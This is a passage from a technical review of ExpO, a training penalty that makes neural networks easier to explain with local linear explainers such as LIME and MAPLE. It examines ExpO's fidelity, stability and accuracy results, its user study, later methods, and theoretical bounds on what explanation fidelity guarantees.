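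For one house in the housing data, the one-dimensional penalty cut LIME's neighbourhood fidelity from 1.15 to 0.02, and the number of features with non-zero coefficients after rounding fell from 11 to 7. The effect is usually smaller, and the starting value of 1.15 is about eight times the average for normally trained networks on this dataset. Among five other houses in the appendix, fidelity improved by between 24% and 99% for four and didn't change for one.

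Simpler-looking coefficients also don't guarantee simpler reasons for a decision. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) trained classifiers with both fidelity penalties and measured how few features would have to change to alter a decision. The resulting models did not give sparse explanations by that measure.

### What happened to accuracy

The full penalty kept accuracy about the same or improved it slightly. The largest relative improvement was on Day, but the relationship in that dataset is almost exactly linear, so pushing the model towards linearity was bound to help. The one-dimensional variant was less reliable. It raised prediction error on Communities from 0.49 to 0.55 and on Day from 0.001 to 0.0058, and the Day result varied widely between runs.

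Plumb and colleagues also tried the standard L1 and L2 penalties, which keep a network's weights small. These improved accuracy about as much as ExpO did. On Communities, L1 and ExpO both reached an error of 0.46, and on Music, L1 and L2 both reached 0.68, against 0.67 for ExpO. The accuracy gains therefore seem to come from regularizing a previously unregularized network, which other penalties can do too. The fidelity gains are mostly specific to ExpO. On Housing, L1 and L2 only moved LIME's neighbourhood fidelity from 0.14 to 0.13 and 0.12 respectively, and on red wine L2 made it worse. Day was the exception, where L1 and L2 reduced the metric by about 85%.

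On the red wine dataset, the penalty seems to have made the network close to a single linear model. The ExpO network's explanations for five different wines are almost identical, with a coefficient of 0.30 for alcohol every time and between 0.16 and 0.18 for sulphates. For the normal network, the sulphates coefficient ranges from 0.13 to 0.38. A plain linear regression does about as well on this dataset. Squaring its error in the MAPLE paper gives roughly 0.66, against 0.64 for the ExpO network, so someone with this dataset could simply have used the regression. On Housing, the linear model's squared error is about 0.31 and the ExpO network's is 0.15, so the network kept the non-linearity needed for accuracy.

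### Hospital deaths and handwritten digits

Plumb and colleagues also trained networks to predict whether patients would die in hospital, using 9,104 cases with 51 features. Accuracy was 83.0% without a penalty, 83.4% with the full penalty and 82.0% with the one-dimensional penalty. On neighbourhood fidelity, where lower is better, the full penalty reduced LIME's score for the "positive" output from 0.182 to 0.051 and MAPLE's from 0.035 to 0.018.

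These explanations describe the network's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. Halving every logit would cut the explanations' squared error by 75% without changing any yes-or-no prediction. Some of the gain could therefore come from less confident predictions rather than a more linear network, although the prediction loss limits how far the logits can shrink.

The same problem affects the test of ExpO-Stability on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The explanations in this test were saliency maps, which score each pixel by the size of the model's gradient. Accuracy stayed at 99%, while the stability score fell from 6.94 to 0.0008. Dividing all the gradients by about 93 would produce the same drop without changing the pattern of any map, and penalizing output changes tends to shrink gradients. Plumb and colleagues found that the new maps concentrated on the presence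 or absence of pen strokes, but they judged this by eye.

### Self-explaining networks

David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola had proposed a different solution in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). A self-explaining network, or SENN, produces coefficients for each input and uses them to predict, so the explanation is part of the model. A penalty in training keeps the coefficients steady from one input to the next. SENN requires a particular network structure, whereas ExpO works with any model trained by gradient descent.

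Plumb and colleagues compared the two on a breast cancer dataset, using LIME and MAPLE to explain both:

| Model | Accuracy | LIME's neighbourhood fidelity | MAPLE's neighbourhood fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpO, tuned for accuracy | 99% | 0.1 | 0.039 |
| ExpO, heavier penalty | 92% | 0.0035 | 0.0014 |
| SENN | 92% | 0.013 | 0.014 |

They concluded that ExpO is more effective because it can produce either a more accurate model or an equally accurate one that is easier to explain. They also described the 0.039 in the first row as an error of around 4% in the predicted probability, which they considered probably acceptable. But 0.039 is a squared error. Its square root is about 0.2, so a typical error is nearer 20 percentage points, which is a lot for a cancer diagnosis.

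A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Plumb and colleagues objected to the whole comparison, writing that "Nobody should apply LIME to SENNs." These networks supply their own explanations, which the reviewer argued are accurate by definition. The objection to using LIME is fair. But a SENN's explanation, like MAPLE's explanations of its own predictions, matches the model exactly only at the input itself, so it makes sense to measure its neighbourhood fidelity.

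The appendix gives SENN's neighbourhood fidelity as 0.000031 and its stability as 0.0021 when it explained itself. LIME's results for the heavily penalized ExpO network were 0.0035 and 0.000024, so SENN's fidelity was over 100 times better and its stability almost 90 times worse. Plumb and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as generally comparable. On this dataset, SENN was the better choice for someone who cares most about fidelity and accepts 92% accuracy, and ExpO was better for someone who wants 99%.

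It isn't clear that SENN's structure generally reduces accuracy that much. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reported 98.7% accuracy on MNIST with their strongest penalty and 99.11% with none, and competitive accuracy on the UCI datasets they tried.

### Right for the Right Reasons

ExpO trains a model so that a line can describe it, regardless of what the model has learned. In Right for the Right Reasons, a 2017 method by Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez, an expert instead marks features that the model should not use, and training penalizes the model's gradient with respect to them. For the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective, an expert who already knew about the problem could mark asthma, and training would discourage the model from using it. ExpO would leave the bad rule in place but could make it easier to notice.

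*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested methods that steer a model's explanations during training. It used data with planted shortcuts and checked the results with six explainers, including LIME and SHAP. Models that relied less on the shortcut did not necessarily have more faithful explanations. Penalties that directly constrain the explanation improved fidelity only in some cases.

### Cost and novelty

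The full penalty requires a lot of computation when there are many features. The number of sampled neighbours must exceed the number of coefficients, because otherwise a linear function can fit all the outputs exactly and the penalty is always zero. With $d$ features and $m$ neighbours, the fit takes on the order of $d^3 + d^2m$ operations for each training point at each step, plus $m$ runs of the network. Going from 10 features to 100 makes the fit take about 1,000 times as many operations. The one-dimensional variant avoids this increase because its computation depends only on $m$.

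One reviewer of the ExpO paper concluded that the method was unusable for high-dimensional inputs, where people most need explanations. The paper's experiments were small enough that each network trained within a few minutes on a desktop processor, and on MSD the one-dimensional variant only doubled the speed. An image with hundreds of thousands of pixel values would require much more computation. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) later adapted the fidelity penalty to images for comparison, fitting the linear model to randomly masked versions of the image, as LIME does.

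The meta-review named lack of novelty as the biggest concern, but it praised the experiments and urged the authors to emphasize their evaluation. Chongli Qin and colleagues had already trained networks to be locally linear in 2019, to protect them from adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that cause a wrong prediction. Plumb and colleagues reply that this earlier penalty uses the model's gradient, so, like the tangent line, it has no adjustable scale. This difference is real but modest. Plumb and colleagues also acknowledge that ExpO-Stability resembles an earlier method for robustness.

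Another reviewer pointed out that ExpO optimizes the same measures the experiments use to judge it, so better scores are unsurprising. The improvement for MAPLE only partly addresses this objection, because MAPLE is a different explainer but was scored on the same kind of measure.

### Later methods

*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, the recent work closest to ExpO, combines ExpO's penalty with a self-explaining network that generates a linear model for each input. It shows that such a linear model can be badly misleading even when its prediction is correct. Suppose the true function is $x_1 + 3x_2$ and the input is $(2, 4)$, so the correct output is 14. Coefficients of 7 and 0 also give 14, but they wrongly imply that only $x_1$ matters.

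The remedy, Local Fidelity Regularization, applies the linear model generated at one point to nearby points and penalizes the squared difference between its predictions and the network's outputs. Unlike ExpO, it needs no least-squares fit, which takes cubic time, because the network supplies the coefficients itself. Its neighbours also lie on lines between real data points with similar labels, which makes them more realistic than ExpO's neighbours, which are made by adding independent noise to every feature.

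On a synthetic function with true local effects of 0.67 and 0.90, a network trained without ExpO's penalty gave coefficients close to zero for both features, while the network trained with it gave 0.66 and 0.91. The two networks had almost the same prediction error. On the step-like data from XAI-Bench, the penalty cut a scaled version of infidelity from 3.95 to 0.13, while LIME scored 3.20 on a comparable standard network. Faithfulness, which the penalty doesn't target, was 0.72, below LIME's 0.79 and SHAP's 0.86.

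The accuracy results are less impressive than the title suggests. Across seven real datasets, the penalty raised the average AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, from 0.808 to 0.818. Plain logistic regression, which needs no special training to be interpretable, scored 0.820. On the dataset with 1,636 features, the penalty lowered AUROC from 0.787 to 0.752.

*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) trains models to support a different type of explanation, the counterfactual, which tells someone what to change to get a different decision, such as how much debt a rejected loan applicant would need to pay off. During training, the method generates these explanations and penalizes the model when they look unlike real cases from the desired class. It also allows for features that people can't change, such as age. Across nine datasets, the explanations'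 average distance from real cases fell by about 16%, and the changes required of people when some features were fixed fell by 18%. On credit-card defaults and MNIST, however, those required changes grew by 18% and 35%.

The gains can also depend on the explainer. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) trained multi-agent coordination networks to concentrate their attention on fewer connections. This consistently improved the fidelity of an explainer that reads the attention weights directly, but results for GNNExplainer were mixed and GraphMask gained little overall. ExpO does better in this respect because it improved results for both LIME and MAPLE, though both explainers fit linear models.

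For language models, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues, much as the ExpO paper does, that explanations computed after training are not guaranteed to be right, because training optimized only for prediction. It proposes building explanations into the model, so that outputs can be traced to parts of the input, to concepts and to training data.

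## Do better fidelity scores make an explanation more useful?

Two NeurIPS reviewers objected that Plumb and colleagues evaluated ExpO on the same measures it optimizes. The gains are real, but better scores don't necessarily help the people who use the explanations. Plumb and colleagues accept that fidelity and stability are only proxies for usefulness, and ran a user study to test it more directly.

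### The house-price study

The study tested a simplified version of a common proposal for local explanations, that someone unhappy with a model's prediction could use the explanation to decide what to change. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a house from the housing dataset and had to raise its predicted price into a target range. They changed one feature at a time by a fixed amount, and after each change they saw the new predicted price and a new explanation. The main measure was how many changes they needed.

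In each of five rounds, participants worked on the same house with two networks side by side, one trained normally and one with ExpO, without knowing which was which. The interface replaced the features' names with labels such as "Item 7" and showed only the size of each expected effect. Pressing "+" moved a feature in the direction that should raise the price according to the explanation. If the explanation was poor, the price could fall.

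Of the 60 participants, Plumb and colleagues excluded six who had at least one extremely long round, which they attributed to random clicking. The other 54 needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the normal one (p = 0.001), a reduction of 30%. When asked which network's explanations were more useful, 28 chose ExpO, 11 chose the normal network and 15 had no preference. When asked which network's explanations better matched how the price changed, the counts were 26, 11 and 17, respectively.

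The published p-values for the two questions, 0.012 and 0.042, match a test of whether all three answers were equally common, which is not quite the right test. But a sign test on only the people with a preference gives about 0.01 and 0.02, so the conclusion holds. The p-value for the steps is harder to assess, because each person contributed five rounds and it's unclear from the paper whether the test allowed for this. One reviewer also wanted the hypotheses and analysis preregistered. Preregistration would have set the rule for excluding people before the study began, which matters because the rule depends on the number of steps, the outcome under study.

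Most participants who preferred the normal network cared more about speed than the explanation's quality. One wrote, "The higher the value the easier to hit [the] goal". Plumb and colleagues suggest that these participants benefited from luck, because the prediction of a network with poor explanations can jump unexpectedly into the target range.

### Did the explanations help, or the network?

The two conditions used different networks as well as different explanations, so the number of steps doesn't measure explanation quality alone. The paper's appendix suggests one way the network itself could have helped. For five houses, the largest coefficient is between 0.31 and 0.36 for the normal network and between 0.43 and 0.47 for the ExpO network. Someone who always pressed the strongest button would therefore need about 30% fewer presses with ExpO, even if both explanations were perfectly accurate.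 That is close to the study's result, but the match may be a coincidence, because participants didn't always press the strongest button and the study may have used different networks. The larger coefficients also can't explain why more people said that ExpO's explanations matched what happened.

Plumb and colleagues also had a simple algorithm do the task. It gives each feature $i$ the score

$$s_i = -\lambda\,\big|\,|c_i| - |y - t|\,\big|$$

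where $c_i$ is the feature's coefficient, $y$ the current prediction and $t$ the target, and it chooses features with probability proportional to $e^{s_i}$. With a large $\lambda$, it nearly always picks the feature whose expected effect is closest to the remaining gap. With $\lambda = 0$, it picks at random.

The algorithm did better on the ExpO network. The paper presents this as further support because the algorithm relies only on the explanations, but it acts on the same two networks as the participants, so the problem remains. The paper's discussion doesn't separately consider the most informative case, $\lambda = 0$, in which the algorithm chooses at random. If random choices also reached the target sooner on the ExpO network, part of the gain would come from the network. Even this control would be imperfect if the algorithm, like the participants, took the direction of each change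 from the explanation. A cleaner study would include a condition in which people use each network without an explanation.

The study also compares only one pair of networks on one dataset. ExpO improves both fidelity and stability on the housing data, so the study can't show whether fidelity or stability helped, or how much fidelity an explanation needs to be useful. The study also lacks a comparison with other interpretability methods, which a reviewer asked for.

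Hiding the features' names kept participants from relying on what they already knew about houses, but it also removed much of what makes the real task hard. A homeowner can't lower the local crime rate, and a person who knows the names might notice that a coefficient makes no sense. The task is also very close to the definition of neighbourhood fidelity, since both concern how the output responds when someone changes the input. The result is therefore weaker evidence about other uses, such as finding out that a model treats asthma as protective. Plumb and colleagues chose not to ask about trust because earlier work had shown that misleading explanations can manipulate it.

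### Fidelity on realistic inputs

Better fidelity is also less useful if it comes from inputs that never occur. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the model $f(x) = x_1 - \beta x_1 x_2^2$, where $x_2$ is always 0 in the real data. On real inputs the model equals $x_1$, so the coefficient of $x_1$ should be 1. But a neighbourhood sampled from a normal distribution also varies $x_2$. If its standard deviation is 1, the line with the best neighbourhood fidelity gives $x_1$ a coefficient of $1 - \beta$. For $\beta = 10$ this is −9, which has the wrong sign for every real input. A narrower neighbourhood reduces the error. With a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the MAPLE and ExpO tests, the coefficient would be 0.9.

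Their mirrored neighbourhood fidelity avoids this by testing explanations only at realistic inputs:

$$\mathrm{MNF}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\left[(f(x) - g_{x'}(x))^2\right]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of the real data and $g_{x'}$ is the explanation made at a nearby point $x'$. In the example, fitting an explanation to this measure gives the correct coefficient of 1.

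The mirrored measure can give a perfect score to an explanation based on the wrong feature. Suppose the data contain a third feature, $x_3$, that always equals $x_1$ but that the model doesn't use. Then $x_1$, $x_3$ and $-x_1 + 2x_3$ are all perfect explanations by this measure, although only $x_1$ describes what the model depends on. Ordinary neighbourhood fidelity would show that $x_3$ has no effect, because it varies $x_1$ and $x_3$ separately. The mirrored measure can also misrepresent rare cases, since an explanation for a patient with an unusual disease may mostly describe how the model treats patients with more common diseases. Li and colleagues therefore present it as a complement to neighbourhood fidelity.

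ExpO networks also had better mirrored fidelity than normally trained ones on every dataset tested. This partly answers the reviewers' objection, since ExpO doesn't train for mirrored fidelity, although the measure still reflects how well lines fit.

### Two bounds on what fidelity guarantees

Li and colleagues proved two results about mirrored fidelity. The first connects it to the model's accuracy on new data. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

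$$\text{test error} \;\lesssim\; \text{training error} + \mathrm{MNF}(f,g) + \rho_S\,\hat{\mathcal{R}}_S(\mathcal{G}_{\text{local}})$$

The errors are mean squared errors. $\hat{\mathcal{R}}_S(\mathcal{G}_{\text{local}})$ is the Rademacher complexity of the simple functions used as explanations, which measures how well they can fit random labels. For linear functions it typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of training points. The factor $\rho_S$ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap:

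$$\rho_S = \int \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(x')^2}\;dx'$$

where $p_i$ is the probability density of the neighbourhood around training point $i$. It equals 1 if all the neighbourhoods are identical and $\sqrt{m}$ if none overlap.

Wider neighbourhoods overlap more, which lowers $\rho_S$. They are also harder to approximate with a line, which usually raises the MNF term. In a simplified case where each neighbourhood covers an equal share $s$ of the data, $\rho_S = 1/\sqrt{s}$. With 10,000 training points and neighbourhoods that each cover 1% of the data, $\rho_S$ is 10 and the last term is about $10/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1$, ignoring constants. If each neighbourhood covers only one training point, the term is about 1, which is too large to be useful when the labels have a standard deviation of one.

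If linear functions approximate a model well over wide neighbourhoods, the model has a tighter upper bound on its error on new data. But a model with poor fidelity can still predict well, and the bound doesn't imply that ExpO will improve accuracy.

The second bound concerns explainers such as MAPLE that fit every explanation to the same limited set of data. These explanations could fit those points well and other points badly. LIME can avoid this problem by sampling more neighbours and running the model on them. For a fixed model,

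$$\text{test MNF} \;\lesssim\; \text{training MNF} + \rho_S\,\hat{\mathcal{R}}_S(\mathcal{G}_{\text{local}})$$

If neighbourhoods are very narrow, each explanation rests on only a few points and may not hold for new ones. In experiments on several regression datasets, the gap between training and test MNF mostly shrank as the neighbourhoods widened. In practice, it is better to avoid very narrow neighbourhoods, even though they score better on the training data.

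The result applies to MAPLE only indirectly, because MAPLE doesn't minimize training MNF. The proof also assumes that the neighbourhoods come from separate data, but MAPLE normally uses the same training points to grow its forest and fit its lines. Finally, the bound is an average, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a single explanation.

Both bounds become useless for data with many dimensions, such as images, where neighbourhoods of practical size hardly overlap. On the lower-dimensional regression datasets, Li and colleagues found neighbourhood widths at which $\rho_S$ grew only as $m^{0.2}$, well below the worst case of $m^{0.5}$, without a sharp rise in MNF.

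### When an explanation carries information

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the prediction. They start with all the functions the model could be, given what the person knows about it, and keep those that give the observed prediction. From these, they keep only the functions that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step lowers the set's Rademacher complexity, meaning that the remaining functions are less able to fit random labels.

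By this definition, an explanation that only repeats the prediction is worthless, even though it is perfectly faithful. The constant explanation that the MAPLE paper used to argue against point fidelity is worthless for the same reason.

Günther and colleagues then prove results for several types of explanation. The most relevant here concern the model's gradient:

- If the model is known to be linear, with limits on its coefficients, the gradient is informative. Together with the prediction, it determines the whole function.
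- If the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient is not informative. One can change a function's slope at the input by altering it in a tiny region, and leave it free to do anything elsewhere.
- If there are known limits on how steep the function is and how quickly its gradient changes, the gradient is informative.
- If only the steepness is limited, the gradient becomes informative when it comes with a guarantee of local stability, meaning a limit on how much the explanation changes between any two points within a given distance of the input.

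These results give ExpO some theoretical support, because its fidelity penalty discourages the curvature that makes gradients uninformative. But ExpO doesn't guarantee the conditions that the proofs require. Its scores are averages, whereas local stability has to hold for every pair of points in a region. The ExpO experiments also use networks made of linear pieces joined at kinks, where the gradient changes abruptly.

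The difference between an average and a guarantee matters in this framework. Another result concerns anchors, explanations that give a rule under which the model's decision stays the same. For decision trees of unlimited depth, an anchor is informative if the rule always holds, but not if it has any exceptions, because a deep enough tree can behave arbitrarily within even tiny exceptions. The same reasoning seems to apply to a neighbourhood fidelity score above zero, since the score is an average.

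This standard is very strict, however. If the average squared error over a neighbourhood is 0.01, the explanation can be off by more than 0.5 for at most 4% of the inputs drawn from that neighbourhood, whatever the model. That would be useful to know, even though the model could behave in any way on those inputs. To know it, the user must receive the fidelity score along with the explanation.

The proofs also use the exact gradient, whereas LIME and MAPLE fit lines over a neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues expect many of the results to carry over to gradients smoothed over small regions, but wider fits depend on more of the function. On the other hand, "informative" is a weak requirement, since any reduction in complexity counts. Günther and colleagues consider it necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and they don't address what people do with explanations. They still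 conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing and regulation unless the developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability.

### Stability can depend on the explainer

A developer who claims that explanations are stable would also have to name the explainer. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three neural networks that classify chest X-rays. They used LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ to produce heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. They measured the overlap between heatmaps from before and after fine-tuning, using 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. An overlap of 1 means the highlighted region didn't change.

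| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 was the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 was the most stable with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 came last with both, so only the top two changed places. The evidence is limited to image models and two gradient-based methods. "Stability" also has a different meaning here, since the comparison is between two stages of training for the same image, whereas the ExpO paper compares neighbouring inputs.

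The ExpO results contain a similar disagreement. On Communities, Housing, Music and red wine, LIME's explanations were more stable with the full penalty than with the one-dimensional one, while MAPLE's were slightly more stable with the one-dimensional penalty. The differences for MAPLE are small compared with the variation between runs. On Day, the one-dimensional penalty improved LIME's average stability score from 0.00015 to 0.0001 but worsened MAPLE's from 0.0000003 to 0.0012, although that last figure also varied widely. The full penalty was more consistent. It improved LIME's stability, and it also improved MAPLE's on every dataset where Plumb and colleagues ran MAPLE except Day, where the change was negligible.

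### Tying methods to specific uses

In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021), Plumb, Talwalkar and three co-authors argue that researchers optimize narrow technical measures while making broad claims about "trust" or "debugging". They propose treating explanation methods as diagnostic tools, like an X-ray, which can reveal a broken bone but doesn't show everything about a patient's health. They want researchers to show that a method works for a specific task, such as detecting whether an image model recognizes tennis rackets by looking for the player.

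Chen and colleagues describe local fidelity as a standard measure for methods that approximate a model, and list MAPLE among these methods. They reject neither, but they object to confusing faithfulness, which is how well an explanation meets its technical goal, with usefulness, which is whether it helps someone do a task. They note that a method should be expected to do well on a measure of its own goal, much as the NeurIPS reviewers said of ExpO. Good fidelity counts as evidence of usefulness only once studies have linked the two for a particular task. After that, researchers can use fidelity to rule out poor methods before running expensive user studies.

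They recommend testing usefulness both with people and with simulations of the task. For the tennis example, researchers could train some models to rely on the player and others not to, then check whether the explanations show which models rely on the player. They also recommend first checking whether a simpler tool would be enough.

The ExpO study took a step in this direction by asking people to find changes that produce a wanted prediction. But Chen and colleagues class this task as the job of a counterfactual explanation, and they warn that a change that works on the approximation may not work on the model itself. They argue that when someone uses an approximation for this purpose, the technical test should fit the purpose. For the house-price task, such a test would measure how often the suggested changes bring the model's predicted price into the target range, and how large those changes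 have to be.
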